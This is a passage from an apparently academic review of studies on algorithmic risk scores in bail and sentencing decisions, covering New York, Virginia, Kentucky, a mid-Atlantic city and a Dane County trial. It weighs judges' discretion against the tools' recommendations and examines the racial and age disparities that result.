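The Harris County study did not follow what defendants did after magistrates made their decisions, so it can't show whether those decisions were good. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) had already tried to answer that question for New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, and much of the later research starts from their study. They used the records of 758,027 defendants from 2008 to 2013 and trained an algorithm to predict who would miss a court date, which was the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law when setting bail. The paper often calls a missed court date a "crime", so its best-known result is easy to misread.

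Judges released over 90 per cent of the people whom the algorithm rated as low risk. They released 48.5 per cent of the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released then missed court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that judges were most likely to release high-risk people when the current charge was minor, and tended to treat low-risk people as dangerous when it was serious. The judges seem to have given too much weight to the current charge and too little to the defendant's history.

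These figures alone do not prove that the judges misjudged the risk, since the judges may have thought jail so harmful that even a 56 per cent risk was acceptable. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues needed to know whether the judges were jailing safer people while releasing riskier ones, but the records cannot show what jailed people would have done if released.

The researchers partly avoided this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge a defendant saw depended largely on who was working that day, so both kinds of judge dealt with similar people. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The researchers took the people whom the most lenient judges had released and used the algorithm to select which of them to jail to match the stricter group's rate. Those people had all gone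 free, so their outcomes were known. If the stricter judges had jailed the riskiest people first, all their extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third did.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the judges' own decisions, without using data on who later missed court. This model is like a judge who always follows the usual pattern and ignores anything outside the records. The table compares three ways of choosing the extra people to jail.

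| Who chooses the extra people to jail | Fall in missed court dates if 6.6 points more are jailed | Extra jailing needed for a 9.9% fall |
|---|---|---|
| The stricter judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| The model of judges' decisions | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| The algorithm predicting missed court dates | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

The model of the judges did better than the judges, even when the researchers built a separate model from each judge's cases. Departing from their usual pattern therefore made judges' decisions worse on average. This is compatible with the Harris County paperwork, because a judge can give too much weight to a real reason for a ruling. However, a minority of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied improved on the algorithm by overriding it.

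The study's main estimates come from a simulation in which the algorithm could also release people whom judges had jailed. Missed court dates fell by about 25 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail fell by about 42 per cent with no increase in missed court dates. The researchers had to guess what jailed people would have done if released, and assumed they would have behaved like released people with the same records. Under the least favourable assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, the gains shrank to roughly 14 and 19 per cent, which is still substantial. Both sets of estimates assume that judges would always follow the algorithm, so they show the room for improvement rather than what a tool would achieve in court.

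### When judges have other aims

Judges can appear to predict badly when they are pursuing aims a study doesn't measure, so Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail, where the law gives judges few aims. Judges may still have others, such as preventing violence, although New York told them to consider only missed court dates. The researchers found that choosing whom to release by the risk of missing court would also have cut rearrests for violent crime by 15 per cent, so concern about violence could not justify the judges' choices.

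Equal treatment is another possible aim. The algorithm would have slightly raised the proportion of people in jail who were black or Hispanic, from 89 per cent under the judges to 90 per cent, and the researchers could prevent this rise with almost no increase in missed court dates. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, attribute two-thirds of the gap between the city's release rates for white and black defendants to the unequal effect of judges' decisions, after allowing for differences in the risk of misconduct.

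The data contained nothing about jobs or families, so Kleinberg and colleagues turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on predicted risk, and their decisions moved towards the guidelines. The researchers argue that judges who were already achieving their aims would have had no reason to change. The shift is weak evidence that the judges had been falling short of their aims, because judges may also follow official guidelines out of deference or to avoid blame.

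### How many judges make systematic errors

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, objected that the New York simulation pooled the judges and assumed that they had the same aims and similar private information. He proved that no set of rulings can reveal a mistake without some assumptions. If a judge may care about every recorded fact for its own sake, or if jailed defendants might have behaved in any way if released, some combination of aims and private information will justify any decision.

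His own test assumes that only certain facts, such as race and age, can change how much risk a judge will accept. Everything else, including past missed court dates, counts only as evidence of risk. The test uses lenient judges' results to limit how many of the defendants jailed by a stricter judge could have missed court. In an invented example, lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants with similar records, and 18 of the 90 miss court. Even if the other 10 would all have missed court, the total could not exceed 28. A stricter judge releases 60 of 100 such people, and 12 of them miss court, so at most 16 of the 40 in jail, or 40 per cent, would have done so. If this judge also releases people of the same race and age but with worse records, and 50 per cent of them miss court, the judge has jailed a safer group and released a riskier one. Private information cannot justify this, because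 both percentages describe the people the judge actually jailed or released.

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases. Between 20 and 32 per cent of them made systematic errors, depending on which facts were assumed to affect the judge's aims. Those figures include a correction for running many tests at once; without it, the range was 48 to 56 per cent. They are minimums, because a judge can make mistakes and still pass. But they also depend on the assumption about aims. If a judge was reluctant to jail people with young children, and those people happened to miss court more often, the test could count the judge's sympathy as a prediction mistake.

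The clearest errors all involved defendants in the safest fifth or the riskiest fifth. Judges treated people at the two extremes as more alike than they were, but no judge failed the test on cases in the middle. Rambachan estimated that letting an algorithm decide only the extreme cases would do at least as well as the judges who made these errors. Letting it decide all their cases could produce considerably worse results, depending on how much weight society puts on unnecessary detention. The data predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges can set bail.

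Supporters of risk scores can fairly conclude that unaided judges often follow simple rules, that these rules differ between judges, and that some judges release riskier people than those they jail. Defenders of discretion can point out that most of the 25 judges passed the test, and that some rulings that look arbitrary in the data have good written reasons. The New York results support warning judges about defendants at the extremes more than they support giving a recommendation in every case.

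### Why the results do not carry over to sentencing

Kleinberg and colleagues warn against applying their method to sentencing, where court data do not measure many of the things a judge must weigh. Rambachan's test has the same difficulty, because it works only if some recorded facts matter to the judge purely as evidence of risk. A past missed court date plausibly matters in that way when a judge decides bail. At sentencing, however, a person's criminal record, age and the seriousness of the charge may all affect how much punishment the judge thinks the person deserves. If all those facts can affect that judgment, researchers cannot use the test to distinguish a bad forecast from a view about blame.

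Bail research also has a simpler outcome to predict than sentencing research. A jailed defendant cannot skip court, so the only unknown is who would skip it if released. In sentencing, the effect of prison on later offending is also uncertain.

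## Sentencing in Virginia before and after risk scores

The best evidence on risk scores at sentencing comes from Virginia. According to Garrett and Monahan, it was the first American state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines. The state kept a database of felony sentences from before and after the change, which Stevenson and Doleac (2019) used in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* to study how judges responded to the scores and whether reoffending fell. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) is a revised version with the same title, and its *Online Appendix* (2023) can be used to check the earlier figures.

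### What Virginia introduced

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required offenders to serve at least 85 per cent of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crime. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal Judicature, the state turned to risk assessment because the extra prison terms would otherwise have overwhelmed its prison budget. The legislature asked a new sentencing commission to study whether a quarter of nonviolent felony offenders could safely receive some other punishment. According to *Risk Assessment*, a guide to the scheme, the commission took this to mean diverting a quarter of those who would otherwise be locked up. Offenders facing prison, which in Virginia means more than 12 months, could be diverted to probation or a shorter stay in a local jail. Those facing jail would be diverted to a sentence with no time in custody.

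The commission built its tool from the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders, looking for facts associated with a new felony conviction within three years. It gave points for the type of offence, age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. After a pilot in six judicial circuits, courts across the state began using the tool in July 2002 for people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud. It covered only people with no violent convictions for whom the guidelines already recommended jail or prison. The commission set the cutoff to identify the lowest-risk quarter, and anyone scoring below it received a recommendation for diversion. Garrett and Monahan report that by 2016, 46 per cent of those who qualified scored as low risk.

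A probation officer or prosecutor filled in the worksheets and passed them to the judge. The cover sheet showed the guidelines' sentence range above a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which was ticked if the score was below the cutoff. The score was on an inside page, with no estimate of how likely the person was to reoffend.

The guidelines were voluntary, but a judge who departed from them had to give written reasons. If the box recommending diversion was ticked, both diversion and a term within the usual range complied with the guidelines. The judge could therefore ignore the recommendation without explanation, unlike Kentucky's bail judges. A judge had to explain a diversion only when the box was blank.

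In July 2001, Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offences that was meant to allow longer sentences. A high score raised the top of the guidelines' range by 50, 100 or 300 per cent.

### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

To find out whether the tick affected sentences, Stevenson and Doleac compared people who scored just below the cutoff with those just above it, as Albright did in Kentucky. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Sentences tend to rise gradually with the score because people with higher scores usually have worse records, so the researchers fitted one line to the sentences below the cutoff and another to those above it, and measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

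The method fails if the people on either side of the cutoff differ in some other way. For example, a prosecutor who wanted a defendant locked up could add a doubtful point to push the total over the cutoff. Such cheating would probably show up as a jump in defendants' characteristics at the cutoff, but the researchers found none in age, race, sex, offence, recent convictions or the sentence the guidelines recommended.

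People just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The estimate in the appendix is almost the same and amounts to about 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of just under 11 months. For sex offences, people just above the first cutoff received sentences about 34 per cent longer than people just below it.

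These results show that the recommendation affected judges' decisions, but not whether it reduced incarceration. Suppose that without the tool, judges would have locked up 70% of people near the cutoff. If they now lock up 64% of those with a tick and 70% of those without, the tool has reduced incarceration. If they lock up 67% and 73%, the gap is still 6 points, but the total hasn't changed, assuming the two groups are the same size.

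### Comparing eligible and ineligible defendants

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing sentences before and after July 2002. Sentencing could have changed over that period for other reasons, so they also looked at sentences for defendants who were not eligible for the tool, such as people convicted of burglary or assault. Suppose the incarceration rate fell from 80 to 77 per cent among eligible defendants and from 75 to 72 per cent among the others. Both rates fell by 3 points, so the estimated effect of the tool would be zero. If the rate among the others had stayed at 75 per cent, the estimated effect would be a 3-point reduction.

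This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that outcomes for the two groups would have moved in parallel without the tool. Those outcomes had not been diverging before 2002. The number of eligible cases also did not change when Virginia introduced the tool, which suggests that prosecutors did not change how they charged people in response.

| Overall effect of the nonviolent tool | 2019 working paper | Appendix to the published version |
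|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | No detectable change | Up 1 point, within the range of chance |
| Sentence length | No detectable change | About 4% longer, on the edge of statistical significance |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | Up about 1 point, statistically significant | Up 0.8 points, within the range of chance |

The published estimates are precise enough to rule out much benefit. Their 95 per cent margins of error exclude falls of more than about 0.7 percentage points in incarceration and 0.3 points in reoffending, from a reoffending rate of about 12 per cent. The working paper had found slight evidence that fewer people faced new felony charges after five or seven years, but the later analysis did not. Measured over three years from release instead of from sentencing, new convictions rose by a statistically significant 1.6 points. This is only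 weak evidence that the tool increased crime, because it is one of many measures tested, but it is no evidence of a reduction.

Judges took the scores into account. Defendants sentenced before 2002 had no scores, so the researchers estimated them from the defendants' records. After the tool was introduced, sentences rose by about 10 per cent for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7 per cent for the lowest fifth. Custody shifted towards riskier people, as the designers wanted, but the total amount of custody stayed the same.

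Stevenson and Doleac attribute this to judges responding to a blank box as well as a ticked one. The commission intended the tick to encourage leniency and the blank box to have no effect. In practice, extra severity towards people without a tick offset any extra leniency towards people with one. Judges diverted 44 per cent of people with a recommendation and 16 per cent of those without one.

Although the commission had designed the sex offence tool to permit longer sentences, sentences for rape fell by about 24 per cent overall, and the chance of incarceration fell by 5 percentage points. Several judges told the researchers that a low score made leniency easier to defend if the offender committed another crime. This result is less certain than those for nonviolent offenders because there were far fewer cases and the researchers had to leave out sexual assault, whose guidelines had changed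 at the same time.

### Why reoffending did not fall

Reoffending did not fall, though it should have fallen a little if judges were locking up riskier people and releasing safer ones. One reason may be that the tool was not very good at telling them apart. Its AUC was 0.58, according to the appendix, near the bottom of the range that Fazel and colleagues found for sentencing tools. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex machine learning model that used many more facts, including race, but its AUC was only 0.59. People convicted of minor nonviolent felonies are fairly alike, so they would be hard for any tool to rank. The tool still had some value, since among offenders who received no custody, the riskiest tenth reoffended at a rate about 14 percentage points higher than the safest tenth.

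Another possibility is that prison made people more likely to offend afterwards, cancelling the benefit of confining them. In the working paper's test of this, people just above the cutoff, who served more time, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven. That is evidence against the theory, but the effect is implausibly large. It implies that doubling an average sentence of 11 months would reduce the share facing new charges by 35 points, when only about a third of these offenders faced new charges at all. The paper found no clear effect on new convictions.

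The tool's influence also faded. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, had shrunk by the third, and was indistinguishable from zero in most later periods. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted fell from 45–50 per cent in the early years to 35–40 per cent by the 2010s. Judges may have found the scores unhelpful, or the effects of training and novelty may have worn off. The before-and-after comparison covers only the first two years, so it probably measures the tool's effect when it was strongest.

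### Young defendants

Stevenson and Doleac's main explanation is that judges were reluctant to lock up young people. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's risk score, while five or more previous spells in jail or prison added only 9. Among people with the same recommended sentence under the guidelines, defendants aged 23 or over were 15 percentage points more likely than younger ones to score as low risk.

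Judges resisted this part of the score. Among defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence, those under 23 received sentences about 23 per cent shorter than older defendants did, after allowing for differences between judges, according to the appendix. The tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and lengthened their sentences by about 12 per cent, or just under a month.

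The researchers replaced actual sentences with simulated ones to estimate what would have happened if judges had fully followed the tool. In the working paper's simulation, young defendants' incarceration rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The size of the increase depends on how "following the tool" is defined, because Virginia's policy gave no instruction for people above the cutoff. The researchers test four rules in the appendix.

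| Simulated rule | Incarceration of all eligible defendants | Incarceration of under-23s relative to older defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk defendants serve no time; the rest keep their actual sentences | Down 19 points | Up 12 points |
| As above, but low-risk defendants facing prison serve 12 months in jail | Down 7 points | Up 8 points |
| Low-risk defendants facing prison serve 12 months in jail and those facing jail serve no time; the rest get the average sentence for their score and guidelines | Up 5 points | Up 11 points |
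| Low-risk defendants serve no time; the rest get the average sentence for their score and guidelines | Down 7 points | Up 16 points |

Every rule widens the age gap more than judges did, but a wider gap does not always mean that more young people are incarcerated. About 27 per cent of eligible defendants were under 23. A rough calculation from the table's first row suggests that incarceration would have fallen by about 10 percentage points for them and 23 points for older defendants. Under the last rule, it would have risen by about 4 points for the young and fallen by about 12 for the rest. The harm to young people therefore depends largely on whether judges can still be lenient with those who score above the cutoff.

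### Black and white defendants

Race was not part of the score, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to score as low risk than black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Much of the difference in scores came from previous imprisonment, employment, sex and marital status. Having no job or spouse has no bearing on how blameworthy a person is, and Virginia later removed such social and economic factors from the tool.

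Even so, the working paper found no sign that the tool widened racial differences in sentencing across the state, though the estimate was too imprecise to exclude an increase of up to 12 per cent in black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. In simulations where judges always followed the tool, the effects on the racial gap in incarceration were small and inconsistent, from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3 in the appendix. Judges had been treating young people more leniently than the scores recommended, but they were already sentencing black defendants more harshly without a tool. This is probably why following the scores would have changed the racial gap less than the age gap.

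The effect on racial disparity was worse in the courts where the tool had most influence. Stevenson and Doleac measured the jump at the cutoff separately for each judge and looked at the half with the largest jumps. In those courts, black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants, and their sentences by about 17 per cent. Some of this came from black defendants' higher scores, and some from judges being more lenient towards high-scoring white defendants. The finding is cause for concern but tentative, because a jump measured from one judge's cases is partly chance, and judges who respond to scores may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Neither the abstract nor the appendix of the 2024 version repeats it.

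The appendix shows that black defendants received sentences about 12 per cent longer than other defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. The difference remained when the researchers also controlled for their own risk estimate, which used race as a predictor, so risk measurable from the records does not explain it.

### Did discretion defeat the reform or protect young people?

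Judges rejected more than half of the recommendations for diversion, and the simulations suggest that accepting them all could have cut incarceration substantially. For anyone who wanted Virginia to lock up fewer people, judges' discretion therefore looks like the reason the reform failed. But youth is also a lawful reason for leniency, whatever the score, and the 2024 version describes judges' departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives". Its simulations also show that strict adherence would have left young people worse off.

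Judges' concern for the young explains part of the record well. They favoured young defendants whether or not the box was ticked, which would be odd if they were only misjudging risk. This concern may also help explain why reoffending did not fall, because judges were being lenient with some of the people most likely to reoffend. But it cannot explain why incarceration did not fall. Most defendants with a ticked box were older, and judges could have diverted many more of them without being harsher to the young.

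Other factors must have kept these low-risk people in custody. Judges may have thought that some offences deserved it, and they may also have had nowhere else to send people. *Risk and Resources*, an interview study of how Virginia judges used the tool, found that the availability of local alternative programmes affected what they did with the results. Prosecutors also had a large influence, since most felony convictions came from guilty pleas, often with an agreed sentence. About 30 per cent of apparently eligible defendants had no score on record. Some were probably ineligible, but commission staff said that officials were less likely to complete the form when the parties had already agreed on a sentence.

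It is also unclear whether judges' private information improved their decisions. Stevenson and Doleac found that departures from the recommendation did not track the researchers' own risk estimate. But that estimate came from official records, so it could not capture a place in treatment or a new job that a judge had heard about in court. Judges' discretion shortened young people's sentences but left black defendants with longer ones, which is another reason not to treat every departure as mercy or insight.

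Stevenson and Doleac also argue that bail studies, including the New York simulation, may have wrongly counted judges' leniency towards young defendants as bad forecasting. This is a fair criticism of the simulation, but it applies less to Rambachan's test, which accounted for leniency based on age.

### Other studies of courts before and after

Virginia is one state, and its tool was a weak predictor. *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Post-Conviction Placements* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019) combined 22 studies that compared people assessed with a tool to people assessed without one. The studies covered more than 1.4 million adults and adolescents at bail, sentencing and release from custody. Its search for studies ended in August 2017, before the Virginia results appeared.

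Across the reviewed studies, tools were associated with less custody, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If courts had been locking up 50 of every 100 people, they would lock up about 39 with a tool. The odds ratio for reoffending was 0.85, which would reduce a rate of 30 per cent to about 27. When the reviewers removed the studies with a high risk of bias, neither result was statistically significant. Some states adopt a tool as part of a wider effort to reduce incarceration, and without a good comparison group, researchers can mistake the effects of the whole effort for those of the tool. In Virginia, where the ineligible defendants served as the comparison group, there was no reduction in incarceration.

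*Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, 2024) reviewed 21 articles on how 13 tools affected racial disparities. Ten found that a tool had neither created nor worsened disparities, eight found that it had reduced them, and three found that it had harmed one group more than another. These results are mildly reassuring, but an article may find no change because it has too few cases to detect one. Virginia's estimate for race, for example, has a wide margin of error. Few of the articles were high-quality comparisons of the same system before and after it adopted a tool, and most concerned decisions before trial.

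## Bail decisions: two natural experiments and a randomised trial

The Virginia data could not show whether judges were right to depart from the tool, because a sentencing judge may have good reasons unrelated to risk. Bail judges have fewer such reasons. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law lets judges consider a fact only if it bears on whether the defendant will miss court or face a new arrest. Judges there have explicit instructions not to hold a refusal to admit guilt against a defendant. By the end of the case, researchers know whether a released defendant missed court or was arrested again, so they can check the decision against the result.

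Albright's Kentucky study examines whether a tool's advice changes judges' decisions. Angelova and colleagues examine whether judges improve on a tool by departing from it. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether judges make fewer mistakes when they see a tool's output. The findings about accuracy, like those from the New York simulation, don't apply well to sentencing. The findings about how judges respond to advice probably apply better, since sentencing judges also have to answer for their decisions.

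### Kentucky: advice added to a score

Kentucky's bail judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before the June 2011 law added a recommendation, and the scoring stayed the same. Albright relied on this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the risk level, using data on about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The law also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. Albright excluded those offences because the switch to citations could have changed the mix of people in jail.

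The simplest comparison is between low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the recommendation, and high-risk defendants, who did not. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31 per cent in the first group, with no similar rise in the second. The effect was large, but judges still demanded money or refused release in about half of the cases where the state advised against doing so.

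After the law changed, defendants just below the cutoff, with 13 points, were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get release without money bail than defendants just above it, with 14. Besides the recommendation, the two groups differed in their risk label ("moderate" at 13 points, "high" at 14) and in the share with a felony conviction (about 40 per cent at 13 points, 60 per cent at 14). Both differences existed before June 2011, when the gap in release was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation. Only 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points got release without money bail, so this is an increase of about 40 per cent.

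Even that may be slightly too high. The law required officers to mention the risk level in the phone call, which they could previously leave out, so some judges may have been responding to a risk level they would not have heard before. Albright estimated how common this was from the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in release rates there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. The ratio of the two suggests that judges had already been hearing the level in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 per cent puts the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is the basis for the estimate of 30 to 40 per cent.

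Albright also looked at people charged with a misdemeanour who scored zero. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in these cases too, from 66 per cent, even though a judge can tell from a minor charge and a clean record, without a label, that the risk is low.

The main weakness is that the data cover less than three months before the law, so the estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise. The study also measured only what judges decided, not whether more defendants missed court or committed crimes, so it cannot show whether the extra releases were good decisions.

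### Recommendations as cover for a judge

If the recommendation had only conveyed information, it should have changed almost nothing, because most judges already knew the risk level. Albright's explanation is that it changed who takes the blame when a released defendant commits a crime. In Albright's model, a judge demands money if:

chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost to the judge of jailing someone < chance of misconduct × cost to the judge of the blame

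Here is an example with invented numbers. Half of the defendants who have to pay will stay in jail, and the judge counts each of them as a harm of 2, so demanding money has an expected harm of 1. If the judge counts the blame for misconduct as a harm of 10, the judge will demand money whenever the risk of misconduct is above 10 per cent. Suppose a recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, and the harm from blame falls to 5. The threshold then rises to 20 per cent, so a defendant with a 15 per cent risk goes free without paying, although the judge's forecast has not changed.

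The model fits the pattern in Kentucky, where leniency increased at every score below the cutoff but not above it. Albright also cites anecdotes from two cities. In New York City, judges have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who later killed, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

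But nobody measured blame in Kentucky, and other explanations predict the same pattern. The law set out how much risk the legislature was willing to accept, and some judges may have felt they should respect that limit. A few may also have followed the recommendation to avoid giving a reason for overriding it. In another version of the paper's abstract, Albright is more cautious about the cause, saying only that the results fit with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

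The argument about discretion depends on which explanation is right. A judge who adjusts to a policy set by elected lawmakers is still exercising judgement within the law, but one who follows advice to avoid criticism has let something irrelevant to the case affect the result, even if the result is lenient. Advice can also shield judges from criticism whatever policy it contains. Albright cites a study of American immigration detention by David Hausman, who found that release rates fell by half after the agency removed its recommendations to release, although the agency changed its risk predictions at the same time.

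### The same advice for black and white defendants

Kentucky judges did not follow the recommendation equally for black and white defendants, even though it depended only on the defendant's score. In a March 2024 version of the paper, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for black defendants. Before the law, black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were released without money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, the rate for white defendants was about 10 points higher.

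If judges had followed every recommendation, black defendants would still have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to be released without money bail, because more of them scored as high risk. The actual gap across all risk levels was 9.3 points, so judges' overrides accounted for most of it.

Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges rather than from individual judges treating black defendants worse. When Albright compared defendants before the same judge, the difference shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5 per cent of defendants were black, while in a handful more than 30 per cent were. Judges in the counties with more black defendants responded less to the recommendation for defendants of all races. Albright suggests that judges in more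 mixed counties expected the recommendation to give them less protection from political criticism, but did not test this. The 2025 version of the paper leaves out the racial analysis, so these results are less secure than the main estimate.

This result is awkward for defenders of discretion. Each judge's policy may have been defensible, but judges across the state were, overall, less lenient with black defendants than with others who had the same scores and advice.

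### Comparing judges with a tool at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020, to find out whether judges make good decisions when they override an algorithm's recommendation. Judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The tool recommended detention for anyone with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16 per cent of defendants. Judges released 54 per cent of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing.

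A lenient judge will often override a tool without disagreeing with its risk estimates. Angelova and colleagues wanted to measure judges' forecasting separately from their leniency, so for each judge they set the tool's cutoff to release the same share of defendants as the judge did. They then compared the share of released defendants who would miss court or be arrested again under the judge's decisions with the share under the tool's.

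Suppose two judges each hear 100 cases and release 80 people. The tool would release the 80 with the lowest scores. Each judge releases 70 of those people but jails the other 10 and releases 10 high-scoring people in their place. The numbers below are invented.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct among the 70 whom judge and tool both release | 7 | 7 |
| Misconduct among the 10 whom only the judge releases | 4 | 1 |
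| Misconduct among the 10 whom only the tool would release | 1 | 3 |
| Judge's misconduct rate | 11 of 80 (14%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Tool's misconduct rate | 8 of 80 (10%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |

Both judges override the tool equally often. Judge A's overrides make things worse, while Judge B has noticed something about those 20 people that the tool missed.

In real data, nobody can fill in the third row, because the judge jailed those people. Like the New York researchers, Angelova and colleagues addressed this by comparing lenient and strict judges who saw similar defendants. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated this for groups of defendants who scored below different cutoffs.

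By this method, Angelova and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. On average, the misconduct rate among the people judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool. They also estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though that figure has a wide margin of error. They report the same 90/10 split in the version published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025.

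Some arithmetic makes the comparison with chance more believable. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released misbehaved, which is about 13 for every 100 defendants. The researchers estimate that 14.7 in every 100 would have misbehaved if judges had released everyone. By that estimate, jailing the other 17 prevented only one or two cases of misconduct, so the people jailed were apparently less likely to misbehave than those released. The estimate is uncertain enough that the jailed group could have been somewhat riskier, but the judges were clearly not picking out the most dangerous defendants.

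The result was much the same when Angelova and colleagues counted only arrests for violent crime as misconduct, or weighted each offence by its cost to society. They also split defendants by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge, in case judges were pursuing some other aim for one group. In every group, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. A more complex machine learning model lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points, so the simple point score already captured most of the predictive information in the records.

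The headline estimate of the share of judges who beat the tool is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about zero to about a fifth of all judges. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases also tended to do badly in the second half, which is some evidence that the differences between judges are real.

This finding is limited evidence about judicial discretion. Judges in this court usually decided from the written report before speaking to the defendant or any lawyer, and the hearing that followed was a video call of less than five minutes. The judges' private information was therefore whatever the report contained but the tool ignored, such as a missing telephone number or a description of the charge. A sentencing judge may have heard from the victim, the defendant's family and a treatment provider, and the study did not test how well judges use such evidence. Every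 judge in the study also saw the tool's advice, so the researchers could not tell whether judges would have done better or worse without it.

### What the better judges noticed

Angelova and colleagues then split the judges into two groups to see what set the better ones apart. The better group includes any judge with at least about a 10 per cent chance of having matched or beaten the tool, so it probably contains some who did worse. On average, misconduct in the better group was 1.5 points lower than under the tool, and in the other group it was 3.5 points higher.

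Both groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, for people with similar scores and records. To see how far the recorded facts explained the difference in the groups' performance, the researchers used those facts alone to model each group's usual decisions. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the tool. The better judges outperformed the model of their own usual decisions, while the others did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups must therefore have come from their use of facts outside the tool.

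The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with no telephone number, though lacking one was a poor predictor of misconduct. They were also more likely to release people whose reports contained a real warning, such as a charge of violence against an adult or an officer's note that the defendant might threaten someone. In a survey answered by 28 of the judges, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, and less on race.

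Unrelated events also swayed the weaker judges. Judges sometimes heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while already on release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly moved. Across all judges, almost all of the drop was among non-white defendants, whose release rate fell by 10 points. Misconduct among released defendants did not fall detectably, and judges soon returned to their usual rates. This is a clear case of noise, since the earlier arrest gave judges no reason to jail other defendants.

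Experience, party, sex and having a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. A court could not easily tell from a judge's background whose overrides to trust.

The better judges' results may also reflect the conditions they set. They were 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If treatment kept some defendants out of trouble, the better judges could have made good decisions without forecasting better than the tool. Angelova and colleagues treat these choices mainly as signs of skill in using private information, but they may also show the value of finding an order that suits the defendant, a kind of discretion that the comparison hardly measures.

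### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial can show whether judges decide better with a tool than without one, which the other two studies leave open. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed such a trial in Dane County in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. At first hearings after an arrest, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without a deposit. In a random half of these hearings, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment's scores and a recommendation. In the other half, the judge decided without the report, but the researchers still worked out what the tool would have recommended. Defendants did not know which group they were in.

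The interim data cover 1,891 cases, about 40 per cent of those in the trial.

| | Judge without the report | Judge with the report |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool both choose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge and tool both choose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool recommends cash bail, judge chooses a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommends a signature bond, judge chooses cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

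The decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 70 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5 per cent when the judge had, so seeing it had a real but small effect. Judges imposed cash bail in about 25 per cent of cases either way.

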